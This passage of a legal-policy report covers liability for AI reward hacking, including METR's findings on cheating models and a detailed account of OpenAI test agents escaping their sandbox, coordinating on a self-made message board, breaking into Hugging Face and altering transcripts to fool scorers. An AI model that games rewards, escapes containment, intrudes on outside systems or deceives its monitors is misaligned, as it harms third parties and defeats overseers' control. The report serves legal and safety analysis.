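# Regulating AI systems that exploit unintended shortcuts: liability and compliance standards

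## How an optimiser finds a shortcut, and what the law asks before it assigns blame

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system that learns or works by maximising a score raises that score in a way that defeats its makers' purpose in setting it. When the shortcut harms someone, courts and regulators find their usual tools hard to apply, because the makers did not choose the harmful act and often had not imagined it. Lawyers disagree about who should pay for such harm, and regulators disagree about what they can require of a firm in advance, when nobody can yet describe the misbehaviour.

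An optimiser is a system that searches for whatever behaviour scores highest on a given measure. Many optimisers learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out behaviours, receives a number (the reward) for each, and gradually comes to favour those that earned more. Developers can seldom measure what they want, so they reward something they can measure in its place, called a proxy reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that defeats its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, calls the same behaviour "specification gaming" and compares it to a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing.

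The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

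Nobody programmed the boat to circle, and the program did not malfunction. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the task specification, not to the learning algorithm, which worked as designed. They add that when the specification is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may never find the unintended solution, but a strong one may find an intricate way to reach it. Certifying a system only once is therefore risky, because a score that was safe to use with last year's system can become unsafe with a better one, even if nobody changes the score.

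### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a complete way of behaving a policy, and write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function and J₂(π) for its total under another. Think of J₁ as the proxy and J₂ as what the makers want. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of possible policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

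J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words: some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the real thing.

In an invented example, a company rewards its automated support system for every ticket (a logged customer problem) it closes. Out of every 100 tickets, the system at first closes 60 and solves 55. After more training, it closes 95 and solves 20. The proxy (tickets closed) has risen while the true reward (tickets solved) has fallen, so both halves of the condition hold. Tickets closed without being solved have risen from 5 to 75, but a manager who sees only the closing rate sees an improvement of more than half.

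A proxy can leave things out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no change of behaviour can raise the reward while leaving the house worse off overall. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, it scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would much prefer the latter. Roughly, omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters, in total, no more than any single thing included, a condition few real job descriptions meet.

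The main theorem is more restrictive. When the system can follow any policy, including policies that act partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them is constant and so ranks nothing. In the simplest version of the argument, suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A weighted coin flipped at the start can choose between these two policies, and the more it favours the best one, the higher the expected value under both rewards. Any other policy has the same expected value as the coin at one setting under the proxy and at one setting under the true reward. If those settings differ, a setting halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable. The settings must therefore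 agree for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and the proxy is equivalent to the true goal for choosing between behaviours.

When the system has only a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues conclude that makers must prevent reward hacking by limiting what the system can do or how hard it optimises, or by not relying on reward at all. They concede that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, because it treats a policy that scores badly but does great good as evidence of hackability, although an optimiser is unlikely to find one. Even when a pair of rewards is hackable, training may never lead to harm.

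*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition closer to legal reasoning. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a baseline policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline did. Suppose the support system goes from 70 tickets closed and 62 solved to 95 closed and 58 solved. Under the 2022 definition the two rewards are hackable, since the last step lost four solved tickets. Under the baseline definition there is no hacking, because 58 solved is still better than the original 55. The ending at 20 solved fails under both definitions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the baseline version as the less strict one. A court that compares a defendant with a reasonably careful person also uses a baseline, and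 would face the same argument over which one to choose.

### Shortcuts in current models

The behaviour also appears outside video games. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that measures AI capabilities, tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The model worked as an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or accounts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result, called the 50% time horizon, is the length of task the model completes half the time.

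METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had run on the same agent software. As a result, METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated the cheating runs.

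| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals, and it cautioned that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation was not fully independent, since OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR reports that this changed none of its conclusions. Whether this model exceeded a regulatory threshold of, say, 40 hours would depend on a classification the testers made after the fact.

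The boat program had no general knowledge of what a race is, so it could not have recognised its circling as a cheat. OpenAI's earlier model o3 seems able to recognise some of its shortcuts as cheats, and this difference matters for any argument about blame. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that when evaluators asked o3 whether one of its own shortcuts matched the user's intention, it answered no in ten out of ten attempts. It reliably answered yes on other tasks. On the task where METR told it not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference, and the model still planned a shortcut in most of its runs.

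The behaviour also occurs outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of them outside coding. In one, a sales assistant on the last day of the quarter cannot reach its quota with valid sales, but its emails offer invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale that it could log as its own. In another, a customer-service assistant must send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the test measures whether it withholds the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. Every leading model tested took the shortcut at least some of the time in a majority of the settings. In four pairs of models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning did so more often than its predecessor, by between 32 and 170 per cent.

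Forbidding the specific shortcut reduced the rate almost to zero in the sales setting, but much less in the coding settings. Together with METR's result with o3, this suggests that precise prohibitions work better than general instructions to behave, which do little, although the models and tasks differ too much to settle the question. But the researchers could write precise prohibitions only because they had planted the shortcuts themselves. They point out that in real use nobody would know every possible exploit.

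Firms can also remove a shortcut instead of forbidding its use. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, ran 13 models through multi-step tasks with tools and found shortcut rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent. Simple restrictions on the test environment, such as removing the model's access to the grader's files, cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 per cent, without reducing success on the tasks. Some models that had scored near zero took shortcuts more often on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on harder ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, warns against pooling the rates from these studies, because each depends on how much of the scoring code the model could see and on who decided what counted as an exploit.

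### Grounds of liability

Suppose one of the 75 tickets that the support system closed without solving was a customer's report of a gas smell. She assumed the matter was settled, and an explosion injured her. Whether anyone owes her compensation depends on the ground of liability her lawyer pleads.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. In the United Kingdom, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm and loss (*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, 2026). The duty dates from Donoghue v Stevenson (1932) and covers acts and omissions that could foreseeably injure people whom they closely affect. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm. This is hard to show against the user of an AI agent, which may take hundreds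 of decisions after a single prompt. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, some steps are foreseeable because the task plainly entails them, and negligence is likely to cover more cases as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically a court describes it. No support manager could have predicted that this system would close this complaint on this day, but anyone who knew the story of the boat could have guessed that a system rewarded per closed ticket might close tickets without solving them. The published tests support the claimant if the court uses the general description, and Thaman's result on tightening the environment gives her an example of a cheap precaution. This evidence helps her much less when nobody has yet recorded that type of shortcut.

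Product liability makes the maker of a defective product liable for the harm it causes, so the customer would bring this claim against the developer that built the support system rather than the company that ran it. A manufacturing defect is a unit's departure from the intended design. A badly chosen reward looks more like a design defect, which is a flaw in the design that every copy shares. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) cites the same provisions for the related limit that manufacturers are generally not liable for misuse or later modification that they could not reasonably foresee.

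Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts come close to this with manufacturing defects. The customer would still have to prove that the closed ticket led to her injury. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes strict liability as a workaround that courts developed for complicated technology, where causation or foreseeability is hard to establish. Some scholars want it for AI generally. *Acting with AI* (2026) traces this position to David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that advanced systems so undermine the usual rules about principals and their agents that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate the loss. *Acting with AI* would rather have courts reconstruct how the person and the system planned the act together, but accepts that pure strict liability compensates victims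 better where no record of that planning survives.

Strict liability gives a maker a reason to look for shortcuts that nobody has listed, because the maker pays for the harm they cause regardless of fault. But the maker also pays for harm from shortcuts that no search would have found. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers true strict liability a viable path for AI, while acknowledging that tort law has not adopted it for physical harm in most contexts.

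An intent requirement has the opposite effect. Some laws apply only if the defendant knew of the forbidden act or meant to commit it. To prove fraud, for example, the prosecutor or claimant must typically show that somebody knew a statement was false. A statute that punished firms for knowingly concealing safety complaints would probably not cover the gas ticket, because the firm's system buried the complaint and no employee knew.

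### Oversight before the harm

Liability rules take effect after someone has suffered. Regulators can step in earlier, and they have broadly three ways of doing so.

Under rule-based oversight, the regulator requires or forbids specific acts or designs. For example, it might forbid a support system from closing a ticket until the customer confirms that the problem is gone.

Under outcome-based oversight, the regulator sets a result that the firm must reach or avoid and lets the firm decide how. For example, it might require that customers reopen no more than one in twenty closed tickets within a month.

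Under management-based oversight, the regulator requires the firm to find, test for and control its own risks, and checks that it does. The support company would have to work out how its closing rate could differ from the share of problems it solves, test for that, and show an inspector the records.

The term "management-based regulation" comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a study of food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. The study contrasts this approach with older "technology-based" and "performance-based" regulation. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends management-based regulation for AI.

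### Where shortcuts strain these tools

A harmful shortcut may be missing from both the designer's specification and the regulator's rules because nobody foresaw it. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the false assumptions behind a bad specification are often details that never occurred to the designer. Regulators are usually less familiar with the system than the designer is. A longer list of prohibited behaviours may not help. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a foolproof specification could require listing an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours, which is not feasible. Coglianese and Crum similarly argue that regulators must know the right actions and outcomes before they can write them into a fixed standard.

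No person intended the shortcut, either. Someone chose the score and someone switched the system on, but neither chose the act, whether it was closing a gas complaint or breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The closest thing to guilty knowledge may be in the model's own output, such as o3's answer that its plan went against the user's wishes. Tort law does not recognise guilty knowledge in an AI system, because it treats the system as an object that cannot bear responsibility. A court can use such a transcript as evidence of what the developer might have discovered by looking, which bears on whether the developer took enough care, not on intent.

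Any rule or test can itself become something to optimise. Bengio and colleagues note that people did this long before machines, as when a corporation seeking profit within the law hires a large team of lawyers to find loopholes. With AI systems, this danger extends to safety tests. METR warned in 2025 that a developer who penalises every shortcut its monitor catches also rewards those it misses, and pointed to OpenAI's finding that such training can produce subtler cheating. By June 2026, METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and said that a later model with a much cleaner record might worry it more.

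## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test of how well two of its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from doing such work, to measure the most they could do. It did not ask them to attack a real company. They did so to get a better score, and damaged a company that had no part in the test.

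### The test and the break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known security flaw into a working attack. Each agent receives a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to extract a secret string of text. OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that any other route would fail. Many of the tasks could not be solved this way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the test's creators estimate 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The three spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records.

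On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. They were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible began leaving notes for other agents in an internal service they all fetched software from. Others found the notes and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. The impossible tasks drove much of the traffic. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

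The agents escaped the test environment and reached the public internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that same internal service. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and on 11 July they began to break into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

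According to OpenAI, its agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine, obtained keys to the company's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code that never went into use. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face told the public the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

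The length of the attack depends on when one starts counting. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and includes a first stage in which the agents moved through other organisations' systems. The State of California counts roughly two and a half days, which fits the time between the first successful extraction of data from Hugging Face's servers and the company locking the agents out.

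Hugging Face found the intruders before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported an attack by an autonomous agent system. The company said that it did not know which model was behind the attack and that it had gone to the police. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies discovered that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials. By then, the attack had been over for a week, and almost two weeks had passed since the first message on the board.

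### How far this was reward hacking

OpenAI calls the episode reward hacking and says the agents ignored the intended task and searched for the solutions online. Hugging Face's investigators reached a similar view. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical post-mortem, said publicly that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune (2026) describes the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

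Wijk and colleagues disagree with Hugging Face about the motive. Hugging Face had a record of what the agents did, while Wijk and colleagues had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. These show that the agents already had the answers, because within hours of the board's first message they had worked out how the test generates its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would examine each transcript and disqualify any flag obtained in an unintended way. The agents therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

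The agents were wrong about OpenAI's scorer. It did not read transcripts, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it had already worked out.

An agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for clues about the scorer would both search through private test data, so it is hard to tell the two motives apart from Hugging Face's logs. This favours the explanation from Wijk and colleagues. However, they had so much material that they had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The motives may also have varied. On 8 July, before any agent had credentials for Hugging Face, some were already asking on the board for public material about the test exercises.

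The difference matters little for blame, because on either account the agents were trying to obtain a score meant to reflect hacking skill without showing that skill. Reward hacking, strictly defined, also requires the proxy measure to rise, and there is no sign that the break-in raised any agent's score. The search of Hugging Face's systems turned up little about the scorer, and at about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended them before they could submit anything. The agents' search for a shortcut therefore harmed Hugging Face without producing one, and a regulator who asked OpenAI only for its rate of successful cheating would have missed the event.

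OpenAI's agents had earlier been rewarded for cheating during training. OpenAI describes one agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the place where the original was stored, copied it and received its reward. Another agent had to make a social media post display a particular update time, although the site offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Each reward made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident, it found that both cheating and unauthorised probing of the surroundings had increased as training went on. OpenAI also notes that users often want an agent to find a clever shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training. Any rule on this subject would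 face the same difficulty.

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined it. The agents' transcripts are awkward evidence for OpenAI because they show that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because it seemed useful to the other agents.

A court would have to treat such records with some care because the agents tampered with them. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset showed an interest in altering their transcripts, always to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found commands with fake recorded output in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every case they found was a small test. OpenAI wrote in its own report, published the same day, that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The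 two statements are hard to reconcile, and a lawyer for either side would want to know which records OpenAI meant.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He brought two claims and did not accuse OpenAI of hacking anyone on purpose in either.

The first rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Bonta as writing that OpenAI had built models that "cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their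 misbehavior", which amounts to an accusation of reward hacking.

Much of the deception claim may depend on the gap between two incident counts. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the higher figure consists of cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Losing control could mean anything from an agent using a forbidden tool inside the test to one breaking into a stranger's server. The gap therefore does not prove that OpenAI hid 50 attacks, but the state can use it to challenge the company's claims of openness, particularly where no incident-reporting statute required OpenAI to tell anyone.

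The second claim is public nuisance, a long-standing ground of liability for conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. A break-in at one company looks more like a private wrong, so the state needs to show a wider pattern. The state lists earlier intrusions at the RubyGems software repository, a German website called DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, and says that agents took data from Australian government websites. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, adds that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the danger this testing poses to companies, public bodies and ordinary internet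 users outweighs any social value it has.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return money it obtained unfairly and give up any profits from the violations. It also asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting every misled user would produce a much larger total. Unless the court counts that way, the order to change OpenAI's practices is the remedy that matters. The court would then have to decide what the order could require, and it cannot simply forbid the agents' next shortcut because nobody knows what it will be.

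OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office on industry-wide safety standards. According to the state, however, OpenAI answered a subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, Stanciuc reports.

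Pusateri's main point may help OpenAI less than it seems to. If every major laboratory has identified the problem, a reasonable developer knew about it, which is the first thing a claimant in a negligence case has to show. A firm is also not excused because its competitors are equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying working radio receivers, which would have brought them a storm warning, even though most of the industry did not carry them either. Pusateri's point is stronger as an argument about enforcement, since a state that sues one company for an industry-wide failing leaves the others free to continue.

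As of 17 November, no court had ruled on either of California's claims. A few days earlier, Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofit organisations had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control what they build. They asked for a halt to further AI development, a remedy that would go far beyond California's (Sostav, *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian summary of a report in the trade publication MediaPost). Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the federal agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT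 in June, pleading public nuisance alongside negligence and strict liability.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. Foreseeability belongs most naturally to negligence, which is not among California's two claims. It still matters to the state's case, because testing that foreseeably endangers strangers is easier to call unfair, and harder to justify by its social value. A private claimant, such as a customer whose dataset the agents opened, would have to prove it directly. Written out in steps, the state's argument runs as follows:

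1. OpenAI knew that the models it was testing were dangerous.
2. It tested them in an environment that was flawed and open to exploitation.
3. It did so without proper oversight.
4. An attack on an outside company is the kind of harm that a reasonable developer would expect from doing these things together.

**What OpenAI knew about the models.** Nobody disputes that OpenAI knew the models could hack, since it was testing that ability with the usual filters off. But a model that can attack when asked won't necessarily attack on its own. The claim also needs evidence that OpenAI knew the models tended to do this, and the company's own chronology provides some.

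| 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI's staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Used a message board and reached the internet without permission, during training | An internal team observed it |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced the scan to the test and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded the shared software service, over which they had gained administrator's powers on 26 June | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaw |
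| 7 July | None in the new runs yet | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |

OpenAI reports that its agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials before July. On 13 May, an agent in training used one user's credential to try to find a missing file, and on 26 May other agents used six such credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May episode was connected to the July attack, but both involved using other people's credentials to access Hugging Face. OpenAI does not claim that its leaders knew of the earlier episode at the time, and a claimant would have to argue that a careful developer would have.

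**What OpenAI knew about the environment.** OpenAI can reasonably answer that it could not have patched the flaws through which its agents got out, because nobody had known about them. It had found the earlier flaw, which the agents exploited in June, blocked it, told the software's maker and replaced the affected service with a fresh copy before it resumed testing. But by 5 July it knew that agents under this test would attack this service and had already succeeded once. A careful developer could have planned for a second success without knowing what form it would take, for instance by cutting the test off from the service altogether, as OpenAI did on 20 July.

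OpenAI's position is weakest on the quality of its oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs, and the company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages to one another. That may defeat an accusation of bad faith, but in negligence a firm is usually held responsible for failing to pass on what its own staff had seen.

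OpenAI has also published evidence that better precautions were available. When it reran the test with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI checked. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI had a good reason to test without its usual safeguards, since a restrained model reveals less about what an unrestrained one can do. That reason is weaker for a reviewer that only alerts staff, because it would not have affected what the test measured.

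The independent investigation cannot settle most of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern of incidents. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues report no important redactions beyond those they note. The chronology above therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's word, and a court that could compel documents might establish a different chronology.

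**The kind of harm.** Even if all of this is right, the state still has to connect it to what happened. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that 700 agents would organise themselves on a message board they had made and take over parts of Hugging Face, but the law rarely requires such specific foresight. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a British case, workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, and a boy knocked one into the hole. The paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. No one could have expected an explosion, but burns were an obvious danger of unattended lamps, so the defendant was liable. American courts broadly agree that a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how a harm came about, although they differ on how closely it must match the general kind of harm that was foreseeable.

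Under this rule, OpenAI's case depends on how a court describes the event. A coordinated attack by hundreds of agents had no precedent, but an agent under test had gotten onto the internet and used a stranger's credentials on an outside system at least once before, in May.

OpenAI's report supports both descriptions. In the security chapter, the company calls the incident the first known case of a collective of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. In the chapter on model behaviour, it calls reward hacking a long-standing problem and links to its post from a decade earlier about the boat that circled for points. A defence lawyer would benefit from citing the first passage, and the state from citing the second.

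The claim that the incident was novel has some independent support. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay that one of the three investigators published after the report appeared, describes it as "an absolutely wild incident". A defendant could argue that if a specialist in these risks was surprised, a reasonable developer might have been too. But she judged the event as an outsider, and a court would care more about the people who had handled the alerts of June and July and had seen the agents take over an internal service days before.

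### If the behaviour really is the first of its kind

If a court accepted the narrow description and treated the attack as something no developer could have expected, it would face a version of a problem that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, posed in *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018). He imagined a hybrid car that learns that it runs more efficiently when it starts the day with a full battery. One evening the owner forgets to plug it in, so the car runs its petrol engine in the garage to charge itself, and the fumes kill the household. The car has found a shortcut to a sensible goal, and its maker can truthfully say that nobody imagined it.

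The family would probably lose if they had to prove that the maker should have foreseen a car that gasses its owners at night, but they might win if they only had to prove that the maker should have foreseen the danger of an engine running in an enclosed space. Ordinary negligence law gives a judge little guidance on which description to use, because it developed around human defendants and simple machines, whose failures are familiar.

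If a defence of novelty succeeded, Hugging Face and its customers would bear the loss. But the next developer could not plausibly claim surprise, because OpenAI's report, the METR and Redwood investigation and the press coverage have made agents that escape their tests a known hazard. The defence therefore benefits whoever is first to cause a new kind of harm. It also discourages developers from looking closely for minor escapes by their agents, since claimants could use the records against them. California is already using OpenAI's unusually detailed report against the company.

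One response is to ask who was best placed to prevent the harm, instead of asking about foresight. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, takes roughly this approach in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), where she argues for bringing AI under product liability. In the Hugging Face case, users and Hugging Face could both have done more, since users had left their credentials exposed and Hugging Face had weaknesses that it closed after the attack. But only OpenAI could see that its agents were loose, and only OpenAI could stop them all. OpenAI was therefore fairly clearly best placed to prevent the harm, even if some of the loss might fall on the others.

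Product liability would still be an awkward fit. It ordinarily applies to products that a maker has sold or otherwise put into circulation, but the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and Hugging Face was not its user. A closer comparison may be the escape of something dangerous from a laboratory, for which some legal systems have long imposed strict liability. Whether software testing belongs in that category is an open question.

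### Why computer-crime law fits badly

If a person had done what the agents did, prosecutors would use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what is authorised, and thereby obtaining information. Another provision covers anyone who knowingly transmits code and so intentionally causes damage. Lesser damage offences require only recklessness about the damage, or no recklessness at all, but the access must still be intentional.

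The agents obtained a great deal of information without authorisation, but it is hard to identify anyone who intended them to. OpenAI's researchers told the agents to attack an assigned target by one specified route, and nothing in the published record suggests that they wanted or expected the agents to go elsewhere. The decision on 27 June to let a run continue may have been careless, but carelessness about what an agent might do is not an intention to enter Hugging Face's servers. The law sometimes treats people as intending whatever they know to be practically certain, but even with the warnings of May and June, an attack on Hugging Face was nowhere near certain.

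The agents planned the intrusion in their transcripts, but a court could use those plans to convict OpenAI only by attributing them to the company, as courts sometimes attribute an employee's intentions to an employer. No settled rule allows this for software. Such a rule would have the odd effect of making a developer's criminal guilt depend on the wording of its model's reasoning. Developers would then have a motive to train their models not to write down such plans, which would deprive investigators of the kind of evidence that was most useful in this case.

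The same Act lets victims sue for their losses, but it expressly bars claims for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware or software. Hugging Face's most natural complaint, that OpenAI built and tested its agents carelessly, comes very close to falling under that exclusion. The Act is therefore of little use against a developer that was merely careless, however serious the intrusion.

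The Act applies more readily to AI agents in cases like Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which reached a federal appeals court in 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the agent entered customers' Amazon accounts without the company's permission and passed itself off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that a customer who may use an account may also send an agent to use it. The dispute is about whose permission counts as authorisation. Intent is hardly in doubt, because the agent went where Perplexity had built it to go and where its users had sent it. By contrast, nobody suggests that OpenAI's agents had permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, but a case under the Act would probably fail because no person had decided to send them there.

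## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Cartel law punishes competitors for agreeing on prices, but two pricing programs can arrive at high prices without any agreement. Computer-crime law has much the same difficulty with the Hugging Face break-in.

A firm that lets a learning program set its prices usually uses its own profit as the program's reward. Profit is a decent proxy for what the owner wants, so for the owner a high price is hardly reward hacking. But the law lets firms pursue profit because competition is supposed to make that pursuit lower prices. If programs learn to make profits without competing, they defeat that purpose and customers pay more, and the owners may not know why their margins have improved.

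### How two programs learn to charge more

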